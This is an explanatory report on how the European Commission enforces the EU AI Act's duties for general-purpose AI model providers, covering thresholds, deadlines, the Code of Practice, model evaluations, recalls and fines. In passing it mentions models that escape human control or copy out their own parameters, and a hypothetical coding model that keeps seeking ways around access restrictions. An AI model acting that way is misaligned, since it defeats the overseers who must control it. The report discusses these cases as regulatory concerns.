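# The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose AI providers under the EU AI Act

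## What providers must do, and the dates on which the rules apply

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It applies to companies that offer AI in the EU, wherever they are based. One part covers developers of general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These developers have had legal duties since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information from the developers, require changes and impose fines.

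Most of the Act deals with what people use AI for. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, such as social scoring, and a longer set of high-risk uses, such as CV-sorting software and credit scoring, which the law allows under strict conditions. The drafters at first meant to regulate only such uses. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, recounts that the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 led policymakers to cover the underlying models as well. Under the Act, a model becomes an "AI system" once someone adds further components, such as a user interface. ChatGPT is a system with a GPT model inside it, and the duties described here attach to the model.

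### Which models and which companies

Article 3 of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently do a wide range of tasks and can be built into many different products. The definition sets no numerical threshold, but the European Commission gives one in the frequently asked questions of its AI Act Service Desk, a help site for companies. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

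The Commission describes 10^23 operations as typical for training a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training data, so a one-billion-parameter model reaches 10^23 after about 17 trillion tokens. The figure is only indicative, because a model above it may lack the generality to qualify and a model below it may have enough.

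The Act sets a threshold one hundred times higher, 10^25 operations, for models with systemic risk. It presumes that models above this threshold match the capabilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the large-scale harms that count as systemic risks, including incidents with chemical, biological or nuclear materials, cyberattacks, manipulation of people, damage to fundamental rights, and AI that escapes human control.

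A company can contest the presumption with evidence that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Evidence of good safeguards is generally not enough, because safeguards reduce a risk that the model still presents. If the Commission accepts the company's evidence, the extra duties end then, but the company remains answerable for the period before. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts.

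The count of training computation is cumulative, and companies have to estimate it before a large training run starts. It includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data, unless those data are publicly accessible. It excludes the computation used to train the model that generated them.

The duties fall on the provider, which is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. An employer that buys chatbot licences for its staff is not a provider. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change is significant. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the company cannot know or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations for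 a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other model. The Commission says few modifications currently reach that level, so ordinary fine-tuning leaves the original developer as the only provider.

Placing on the market means the first commercial supply of a model for distribution or use in the EU, whether paid or free. An open-source release can qualify. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model also qualifies if the provider builds it into its own system and offers that system in the EU or puts it into service there, even if no outsider receives the model directly. Purely internal uses that affect nobody's rights are exempt, unless the model has systemic risk.

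The AI Act does not cover research, testing or development done before a model is placed on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. This exclusion is in Article 2, as it appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act.

### The duties

Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose AI model must:

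- keep technical documentation of the model and give it to the AI Office on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes detecting and respecting rightsholders' opt-outs;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

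The AI Office, which supervises these models, is part of the Commission rather than a separate agency, and the Act's references to it legally mean the Commission. Providers must document a model's training and testing process and the results of its evaluations (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 53*), as well as its known or estimated energy consumption. A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market.

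Open-source developers get a partial exemption. If the licence allows free use, modification and distribution, and the weights and architecture are public, the provider does not have to prepare documentation for authorities, give information to downstream companies or appoint a representative. It must still provide a copyright policy and a training summary. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

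Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties under Articles 52 and 55. They must:

- notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing 10^25 operations, or of knowing that it will;
- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether these come from the model's development, its release or its use;
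- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against unauthorised access, theft and leaks.

The two-week period for notifying the Commission can start while the model is still in training, because a company usually knows in advance how much compute it has set aside. This is in slight tension with the exclusion for development before a model is placed on the market, but the Commission treats notification as one of the straightforward duties and expects it without delay.

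What counts as a serious incident is less settled. The Act's definition, written for AI systems, covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. A model that breaks into another company's network might cause none of these. In its Service Desk FAQ, the Commission says the reporting duty also covers serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its infrastructure, including cyberattacks and cases where a model copies out its own parameters. This interpretation may be the most consequential part of the FAQ for frontier developers, though a provider could dispute it in court.

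### The dates, and what the Omnibus moved

The Act came into force in 2024, but its rules apply in stages. In July 2026 the EU changed some of the later dates through an amending law, the AI Omnibus.

| Date | What begins to apply | Changed by the Omnibus? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | No |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the first eight practices | No |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models | No |
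| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over those providers | No |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | New rule |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models placed on the market before 2 August 2025, after a grace period | No |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for sensitive uses, such as recruitment | Yes, from 2 August 2026 |
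| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Yes, from 2 August 2027 |

The Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the Commission's powers over model providers began. Its preamble justifies postponing the high-risk rules by citing delays in technical standards and in setting up the national authorities that would supervise high-risk systems. Neither delay held up the rules for general-purpose models, because the Commission supervises those models itself and had a compliance code ready in 2025.

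Article 113 of the Act sets a general starting date of 2 August 2026 and lists exceptions. The Omnibus rewrote the exceptions for the bans and the high-risk rules and added one for some technical articles. It did not change the exception for model providers' duties or the general date, which determines when the enforcement powers apply. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, confirms that the general date stands, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini likewise concludes that the Omnibus does not affect the August 2026 powers. A company that sells recruitment software therefore has sixteen more months to comply, but OpenAI and Google get no extra time as model developers. The Omnibus also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which increases the office's oversight of such developers.

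### The Code of Practice and who signed it

The Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, details how providers can meet broadly worded duties such as "assess and mitigate systemic risks". Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office wrote the voluntary code, working through more than 1,600 written submissions. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, while the chapter on safety and security is only for those with systemic-risk models.

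The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission concentrates its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code. This gives signatories a practical advantage but not immunity. According to the preamble to the Omnibus, such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a signatory complies with the law.

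The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must prove its compliance with the transparency and copyright duties by other means. The large Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list, nor is Meta, which publicly refused to sign.

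Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, gave the reasons on 18 July 2025. He said that the Code creates legal uncertainties for developers and contains measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He also predicted that it would throttle the development and deployment of frontier models in Europe and stunt European companies that want to build on them. The European Commission disagrees, maintaining in its questions and answers on the Code that the Code neither creates new obligations nor extends existing ones.

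The Commission is formally right, because a company can decline to sign the Code and comply in some other way, but in practice the Code also affects companies that refuse it. In a separate set of questions and answers on the signing process, the Commission explains that non-signatories must report their measures and show why these are sufficient, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code. They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. Meta can therefore avoid committing to the Code's measures, but it will probably still have to explain how its own measures compare with them. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories were expected to get lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration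 accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

### The year without enforcement

The duties took effect only three weeks after the Code came out, and some of its measures, such as those on cybersecurity, take longer to put in place. The Commission therefore announced, on two pages that differ in wording, how it would treat companies that had signed the Code but were not yet following all of it.

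The Commission's general page on the Code, last updated on 20 July 2026, sets out a more lenient approach. In the year from 2 August 2025, the AI Office "will not consider" such signatories to have broken their commitments and "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act". It will assume good faith and work with them towards full compliance. From 2 August 2026, the Commission "will enforce full compliance" with all the obligations, including through fines.

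On the page about signing, the AI Office says it "will not necessarily consider" the same companies to have broken their commitments. That page repeats the assumption of good faith but omits the assurance about violations of the Act. If the Commission later held a signatory's slow implementation of the Code in early 2026, for example, against it, the signatory would have a decent argument based on the general page and a much weaker one based on the page about signing. A company whose shortcomings continued past 2 August 2026 could not rely on either page.

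The Commission made a similar statement on the Service Desk about providers generally. It recognised that some could not fully implement the Code, or equivalent measures, by August 2025, and planned to spend the first year on technical exchanges at working level. These became known as technical compliance dialogues, which are informal talks between the AI Office and a provider about how the provider meets its duties.

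The AI Office's dialogues with providers continued after its enforcement powers took effect. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, a later answer from the European Commission's Service Desk, the AI Office calls the dialogues its "first tool of choice" and says that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". It intends to continue and, if anything, intensify them. The formal powers, which range from requests for information to fines and the withdrawal of a model, are for cases where the dialogues "are not sufficient".

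This is compatible with the promise to enforce full compliance with fines, though it sounds milder. A provider that fixes problems during the talks may never receive a formal request, but one that stalls now risks a fine. The AI Office also does not have to rely on the providers' own accounts, because it has opened a secure reporting tool for whistleblowers who work with AI companies and a channel for businesses that build on a general-purpose model to report its provider.

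## When a model counts as already on the market

Under Article 111(3) of the Act, a provider that placed a general-purpose AI model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply. The relevant date is when the provider first supplied the model in the EU, regardless of when it trained the model or launched it elsewhere. A model that went on sale in the United States in June 2025 and in the EU that September does not qualify for the later deadline.

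Developers keep training their models after release, and Article 111(3) leaves open whether an improved version keeps the original's deadline. The answer depends on whether the two versions count as the same model.

### One pre-training run, one model

Developers first pre-train a large model in a long run on a huge amount of data, which gives it general abilities, then refine it in post-training, for instance into a chatbot or a coding assistant. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, while a new large run produces a new model. A model's lifecycle starts with its large pre-training run and includes all later work by the provider or on its behalf, before or after release. The grace period covers older models "throughout their entire lifecycle",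 so a new version from the same run keeps the old deadline.

A model's product name does not affect whether it counts as already on the market. In its Service Desk FAQ, the European Commission notes that providers often do significant post-training on a model already on the market and sell the result under a new name. Providers also make small changes all the time, and the Commission says it is currently hard to draw a good boundary between changes that matter and those that do not. It therefore goes by the pre-training run "for now", to give providers legal certainty. It accepts that the grace period may, as a result, still apply to a release "happening now".

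According to Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025), the Commission's earlier working documents were stricter, treating a provider's own modification as a distinct model if it used more than a third of the original training compute. The final guidelines apply that limit only to modifications by other companies. A provider could therefore use more compute on post-training than on pre-training and still have the same model, unless the further training itself amounted to a large pre-training run. The guidelines define such a run as the foundational one that builds a model's general capabilities. Resuming training of an old model on trillions of new words comes close to this, but the guidelines do not specify when further training becomes a large pre-training run.

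Law firms differ in how far they trust the rule. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) concludes that later development by the original provider never creates a new model, while Clifford Chance says only that the rule supports an argument that the grace period still applies. Some caution is sensible because the guidelines are not binding and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act.

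The Act's text can be read either way on whether an older model still counts as already on the market after it is modified. Older high-risk AI systems lose their exemption once someone significantly modifies them, and Article 111(3) has no such condition for models. But recital 97, in the Act's preamble, says that models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models", whoever does the modifying. The contrast with high-risk systems is probably the stronger argument because it rests on the Act's articles, which a recital only helps to interpret.

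### Three invented releases

The table applies the Commission's reading to three cases as they would stand in December 2026.

| Release | Who must comply, and from when | Can the Commission enforce the duties now? |
|---|---|---|
| Company A first sells a model in June 2025, trains it further and releases it under a new name in November 2026 | A, by 2 August 2027 | No, but it can check whether the grace period applies |
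| Company B first sells a model from a new pre-training run in September 2025 | B, from its release in September 2025 | Yes |
| Company C modifies Company D's older model with more than a third of the original compute and releases the result in October 2026 | C, from October 2026, for the modification; D, by 2 August 2027, for the original | Yes, against C only |

Suppose that Company A used 8 × 10^24 operations for the June 2025 version and another 4 × 10^24 for the one released in November 2026. The total of 1.2 × 10^25 exceeds the threshold for systemic risk. Article 111(3) covers all the obligations in the Act, so the additional duties for models above the threshold also appear not to apply until August 2027. If so, Company A could sell the model for about nine months before it has to assess the systemic risks, even though the Act presumes the model to be among the most capable.

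Company B began its pre-training run in March 2025 and used 5 × 10^25 operations. The early start does not help, because no version was on the EU market before 2 August. If B had released even a free preview from the same run in July, the September version would have had until 2027 to comply. B also had to notify the Commission before its launch. The Commission expected any company that was already training or planning a model with systemic risk on 2 August 2025 to notify it within two weeks. If this was B's first such model, the Commission promised to give "particular consideration" to its difficulties, but did not offer an exemption.

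Company D trained its model with 3 × 10^24 operations and released the weights in early 2025. Company C then spent 1.2 × 10^24 operations modifying it, or 40% of the original compute, and so became the provider of the modified version. Clifford Chance likewise concludes that the rules should apply to a third party that significantly changes an older model after the cut-off, although the guidelines do not call the result a new model. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* points out that C would also have had until 2027 to comply if it had released its version before 2 August 2025.

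C's duties cover only its changes to D's model. It has to document those changes and summarise the data it added, but not the data D used. If D's model had systemic risk, C's version would too, and C would have to notify the Commission and meet the additional duties for such models.

If D had done the same extra training itself, the result would still have counted as D's old model, with no duties until August 2027. The Commission justifies the one-third rule by saying that a modification of this size probably changes the model significantly, and that the original provider cannot foresee how someone else's modification will change the systemic risk. This is a good reason to put duties on C, but it does not explain why an equally large change by D should leave D's grace period intact.

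The threshold is relative because training compute grows with model size as well as the amount of data, so a fixed threshold would catch modifiers of larger models with less data. If C can neither learn nor estimate how much compute D used, the fallback threshold applies, which is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 operations. A third of D's actual compute is 10^24, thirty times as much. C could therefore become a provider after a fairly small modification because D kept its compute secret.

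Compute is also a rough measure of change. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, describes institutions that quickly and materially changed the capabilities of open models by fine-tuning them with far less than a third of the compute. Because the one-third figure is only indicative, the Commission could still treat such a modifier as a provider, which a company that checks only its compute would not expect.

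### Who can tell which deadline applies

A provider knows which pre-training run its release came from, but the European Commission acknowledges that it may need "non-public technical details" to find out. It can now demand these details through a request for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first such requests to 24 August 2026. Authors, publishers and companies that build on the models cannot demand these details, and they often cannot tell whether a provider is breaking the law or still has time to comply.

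The question of when a model counts as already on the market complicates much of the public criticism. The digital-policy group Open Future objected in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral's 3-series without meaningful summaries of their training data. OpenAI had released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the cut-off. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) still found no summaries from the leading developers in March 2026. They suspected that companies were exploiting the gap between when the duty began and when enforcement would begin.

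The objection is sound for any model that is new in the Commission's sense, but a release date after 2 August 2025 does not prove that a model is new. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reports that, before enforcement began, the Commission was still assessing whether newer models had immediate obligations.

In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), published on 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin left out models that it thought had until 2027 to comply. The lab could not determine the status of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for Sol, and the lab could not tell whether Luna was Sol's base model. If it was, Sol might not need its own summary. The lab plans to treat such models as separate in future, partly because of their technological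 advances.

That would give the public more information, but the Commission uses a different test, under which better capabilities alone do not make a new model. AIAL's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now has 80 summaries and 46 models that the lab thinks lack a required one. The lab calls this analysis preliminary, and some of the 46 may lawfully lack a summary.

The training summary could clear up much of this, because it shows when the model came onto the EU market and whether it derives from an earlier model. But the grace period also postpones the duty to publish the summary. A missing summary may therefore mean that the provider is in breach, that the provider has until 2027 to publish one, or that a summary for another version already covers the release.

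*Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) states that OpenAI did not make GPT-5.2 by modifying or fine-tuning an earlier model, and that the model came onto the EU market on 11 December 2025. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) state the same for those models, with market dates of 23 April 2026 and 3 September 2026 respectively. By OpenAI's account, none of the three has a grace period, and the Commission can enforce the duties for all of them. Each summary also covers "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle" but does not list them, so they do not resolve the question about Sol.

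Providers are supposed to publish the summary by the time they place the model on the market. OpenAI dated the first version of its summary for GPT-5.2 more than seven months after the model's release, and the first version for GPT-5.5 three months after. Both are dated in the last days of July 2026, just before the Commission's enforcement powers began. The summary for GPT-6 Astra is dated the day before the model's release.

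The rule gives providers the legal certainty the Commission promised, since they can apply it from their own records. The compute limit in the earlier drafts would have ended the grace period for heavily retrained models, but outsiders could not have checked that either, because providers seldom publish their compute figures. Outsiders would benefit more if every provider that relies on the grace period had to publish the date its model first came onto the EU market.

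### Older models with missing records

By August 2027, providers of older models must account for training they did years earlier, sometimes with incomplete records. The European Commission does not require them to retrain a model or make it "unlearn" particular data if they cannot do this for past actions, if some information about the training data is no longer available, or if retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. They must clearly disclose and justify any such case in their copyright policy and training summary.

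The wording awkwardly presents missing information as a reason not to retrain rather than a reason to leave a gap in the summary. Clifford Chance reads it as allowing gaps in the summary too, which is the sensible reading, since a provider cannot summarise records it no longer has. The guidelines do not define a disproportionate burden, so a provider takes a risk if it leaves out old records only because they are expensive to search.

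Some providers have not waited for the deadline. AIAL lists summaries from Microsoft for Phi-1 and Phi-2, two small language models from 2023.

The concession does not cover the duties that concern the model as it is today. A company that has lost its records of which websites it crawled in 2021 can explain this in its summary, but if its model has systemic risk, it must still meet all the extra duties for such models by 2 August 2027.

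## The powers, from a request for information to a fine

Suppose Company E, an American developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, began selling a new model in the EU in October 2026. E used 5 × 10^25 operations to train it, so the Act presumes systemic risk, and the model came out too late to qualify for the grace period. Company F, a small Dutch firm, builds a coding assistant on the model. F's engineers find that the assistant keeps looking for ways around access restrictions, and E's documentation does not mention this behaviour. E may have broken its duty to tell downstream companies about the model's limits (Article 53) and its duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks (Article 55).

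The Dutch authorities cannot pursue E for either breach. Article 88, in Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. A national authority that needs help with its own work under the Act can only ask the Commission to step in.

### How a case can start

Article 89 lets the AI Office monitor providers on its own initiative, including whether they keep to the Code of Practice. It also gives downstream providers such as F the right to complain. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), F must explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider and give enough detail for the Commission to assess the alleged breach.

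F must also identify itself, which is awkward for a small firm whose main product runs on E's model. The Commission handles complaints confidentially, but E may get access to the case file later. The procedural rules treat anyone who volunteers documents for formal proceedings as agreeing to that access, though they protect business secrets and other confidential information.

An employee of E can report to the AI Office anonymously through its whistleblower tool, and stay anonymous while answering follow-up questions, according to the European Commission. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission as saying that the EU's Whistleblower Directive covers such reports from 2 August 2026. Before then, whistleblowers had no legal protection if their employer retaliated against them for breaking a non-disclosure agreement.

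The Scientific Panel can also alert the Commission. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts in June 2026 for two-year terms, according to its announcement, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and its members include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. According to the Commission, the panel held a special meeting in October on incidents in which developers lost control of models.

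Under *Article 90*, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of members for an alert, or 31 votes on a full panel. Once the AI Office has all the information it asked for, it has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. It can close the alert without acting, so the panel cannot force an investigation.

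### The request for information

The AI Office would probably first raise F's complaint with E in a technical compliance dialogue. If E's answers are vague, the Commission can send a request for information. *Article 91* allows it to request the documentation that E already has to keep, and anything else it needs to assess whether E complies, even if it does not suspect a breach.

The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. Before sending it, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with E. The Act provides for this dialogue, unlike the informal compliance talks, and an invitation to it affects how long the Commission has to impose a fine. When the Scientific Panel needs information from a provider for its own work, it can ask the AI Office to request it, if a third of the panel's members agree and the AI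 Office finds the request necessary and proportionate.

Suppose the Commission asks E for all its internal tests of how the model behaves when it works as an agent. E sends the tests that went well and leaves out two that did not. The Commission can fine E for the incomplete answer even if the model complies with the Act. E's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but E remains fully responsible for what they send.

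### Testing the model

Next, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, after consulting the AI Board. *Article 92* gives two grounds for an evaluation. The AI Office may check whether a provider complies with the Act if an Article 91 request has not produced enough information. It may also investigate EU-level systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The second ground applies only to models with systemic risk and does not require an earlier request for information, so in an urgent case the AI Office could start testing E's model without waiting for documents.

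The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which has been in force since 10 August 2026. The Commission has to specify what access it wants, by what technical means and by when. It can ask for:

- the model's source code and its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour;
- access to the infrastructure that hosts the model;
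- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while interacting with the model;
- every level of access that E's own employees have.

This access goes well beyond what a paying customer gets. A customer usually reaches a model through the developer's filters, so a customer's tests show how the model and filters behave together. With internal access, the AI Office could test E's model without the filters. It can also set minimum speeds to prevent E from providing a connection too slow for serious testing.

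The Commission may also require E to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. Otherwise E could see the test questions and train the model to pass them. But logs also help a company notice when someone is copying its weights, and Article 55 requires E to protect the model against theft. The regulation limits the requirement to what is necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation, so E has some room to argue for keeping its security logs.

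These are much stronger rights than the AI Office had before August. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) reported that the office and its outside evaluators had struggled for months to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. When it judges their independence, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they have evaluated models for the Commission before. It must also consider their contracts with E or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. The Commission weighs these factors, so a recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. A stricter rule would probably leave too few candidates, since companies that are good at testing frontier models often work for the developers.

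The experts must declare their interests and have adequate security arrangements. E may object to an expert, but its objection can lead to the expert's dismissal only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. Even then, the Commission may decide to keep the expert.

### Corrections, commitments and recalls

Suppose the tests confirm what F's engineers saw. Article 93 allows the Commission to request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission can tell E to comply with Articles 53 and 54, for example by correcting the documentation it gives to F. It can require E to reduce a risk if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at EU level. And it can require E to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

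The first of these powers does not cover Article 55, so if E's risk assessment is poor, the Commission cannot use that power to make E redo it. It would have to either evaluate the model and find a serious concern, or fine E for the breach. Strangely, Article 93 does not require such a finding for a recall, which only has to be necessary and appropriate. A court would presumably expect strong evidence before accepting so drastic a measure, but Article 93 does not explicitly require it.

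The Commission can fine a provider that ignores what Article 93 calls a "request". The Commission cannot itself turn off E's model. E could recall the model fairly easily by cutting off its European customers, because they use it on E's servers. A developer that had published its model's weights could stop distributing them but could not retrieve copies already downloaded.

E can avoid an imposed measure by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. It might promise, for instance, to stop the model from running commands outside a user's project folder until it passes agreed tests. The Commission can make these commitments binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Only providers of models with systemic risk have this option. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares it to EU competition law, where companies can settle a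 case by changing their behaviour, without a formal finding that they broke the law.

The option suits both sides because E avoids a long dispute and the AI Office gets a quicker fix. The danger is that the Commission accepts vague promises. If E breaks its commitments or they do not work, the Commission can reopen any formal proceedings it has closed.

### Interim measures

The implementing regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. Such an order can keep a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight.

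Interim measures may be the part of the procedure most open to legal challenge. The section of the Act on the Commission's powers over model providers does not mention them, and the Act required only detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards from the Commission. E could argue in court that the Commission gave itself a new power. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict or withdraw a model, and that the regulation only sets out how to do this quickly. Article 101 does not list disobeying an interim order as a separate ground for a fine, so the Commission would have a stronger case if it also requested the measure under Article 93.

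### Formal proceedings

The Commission can take all the steps described so far, including requesting information and evaluating a model, without opening the formal proceedings that can end in a fine. It can also open those proceedings without first evaluating the model, and the regulation sets no deadline for finishing them.

Before it can fine E, the Commission has to send E its preliminary findings and let it respond. E gets at least 21 days and can ask for more, but the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. The reply may run to 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. At the permitted maximum of 4,700 characters a page, that is close to 40,000 words of English, so the deadline is likely to be a bigger problem for E's lawyers than the page limit.

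E can ask to see the file only after receiving the preliminary findings. It gets every document the findings mention, with confidential parts blacked out. Outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom E has named in advance can normally see the other documents on the file without redactions, except for the Commission's internal papers and some other official material. They must not tell E what they learn. This protects F and E's competitors, but E's own engineers, who know the model best, may have to answer evidence they have seen only in part.

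If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings with a formal decision. If a complaint led to the proceedings, the complainant has a right to comment before the Commission closes them.

The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine, or five years from the day the breach ends if it is continuing. Each investigative step restarts the five years, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court. Suppose E's breach ends on 1 March 2027. The Commission would normally have until 1 March 2032. If it sends another request for information on 1 March 2031, it has until 1 March 2036, and further steps could extend this to 1 March 2037 at the latest. Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it, and this period can also be interrupted or suspended.

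### How large a fine can be

The European Commission's text of *Article 101* allows fines for four kinds of conduct, if the provider acted intentionally or negligently:

- infringing the relevant provisions of the Act;
- failing to comply with a request for information, or answering it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly;
- failing to comply with a measure under Article 93;
- failing to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

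The same cap applies to all four, which is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the cap once turnover exceeds €500 million.

| Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum fine as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million | 7.5% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
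| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |

Small companies therefore face a higher cap relative to their size. Elsewhere in the Act, small and medium-sized firms get the lower of the two limits, but Article 101 has no such rule. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million could in theory be fined more than its annual revenue, though the requirement that fines be proportionate should prevent this.

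Christoph's May 2026 article on the legal site Lawfare gives a lower cap of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for providers that fail to answer requests for information or refuse access to a model. The law does not support this. Christoph probably took the figures from Article 99(5), which sets the same cap for giving misleading information to national authorities and to the bodies that certify high-risk systems. Company E could be fined up to €600 million for its incomplete answer, compared with €200 million under the lower cap.

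Christoph correctly notes that other EU digital laws have higher caps. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, allows fines of up to 4% of turnover, and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, up to 6%. For E, these come to €800 million and €1.2 billion. The AI Act also allows fines of up to 7%, or €1.4 billion for E, for using AI in ways it bans. But the Commission fines model providers directly, whereas the GDPR relies on national authorities, some of which have been slow and understaffed.

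The cap is a poor predictor of what E would pay. The Commission has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and any commitments E made under Article 93 or in a code of practice. E can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

### Who does the work

The AI Office had 145 staff in six teams in July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The regulation and compliance team had 34 people and the AI safety team 38. The Commission had proposed 38 more posts for the new enforcement work, but these still depended on the EU's 2027 budget.

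Critics think this is too few. Pour Demain, a think tank whose report Christoph cites, called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The two teams most relevant to that work have 72 people between them, so even if all 38 new posts went to supervising these models, the total would be 110. In May 2026, five members of the European Parliament from several political groups told the Commission that the office's expected resources did not match "the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks", according to The Next Web.

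Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement, and concluded that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. This is sensible advice for an office of any size, because those companies' models are the most likely to pose systemic risks.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, defended the AI Office's capacity in a reply to a member of Parliament. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* quotes her as saying that the safety unit has over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The office can also draw on the Scientific Panel and hire outside evaluators, and it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, as Mätzler notes.

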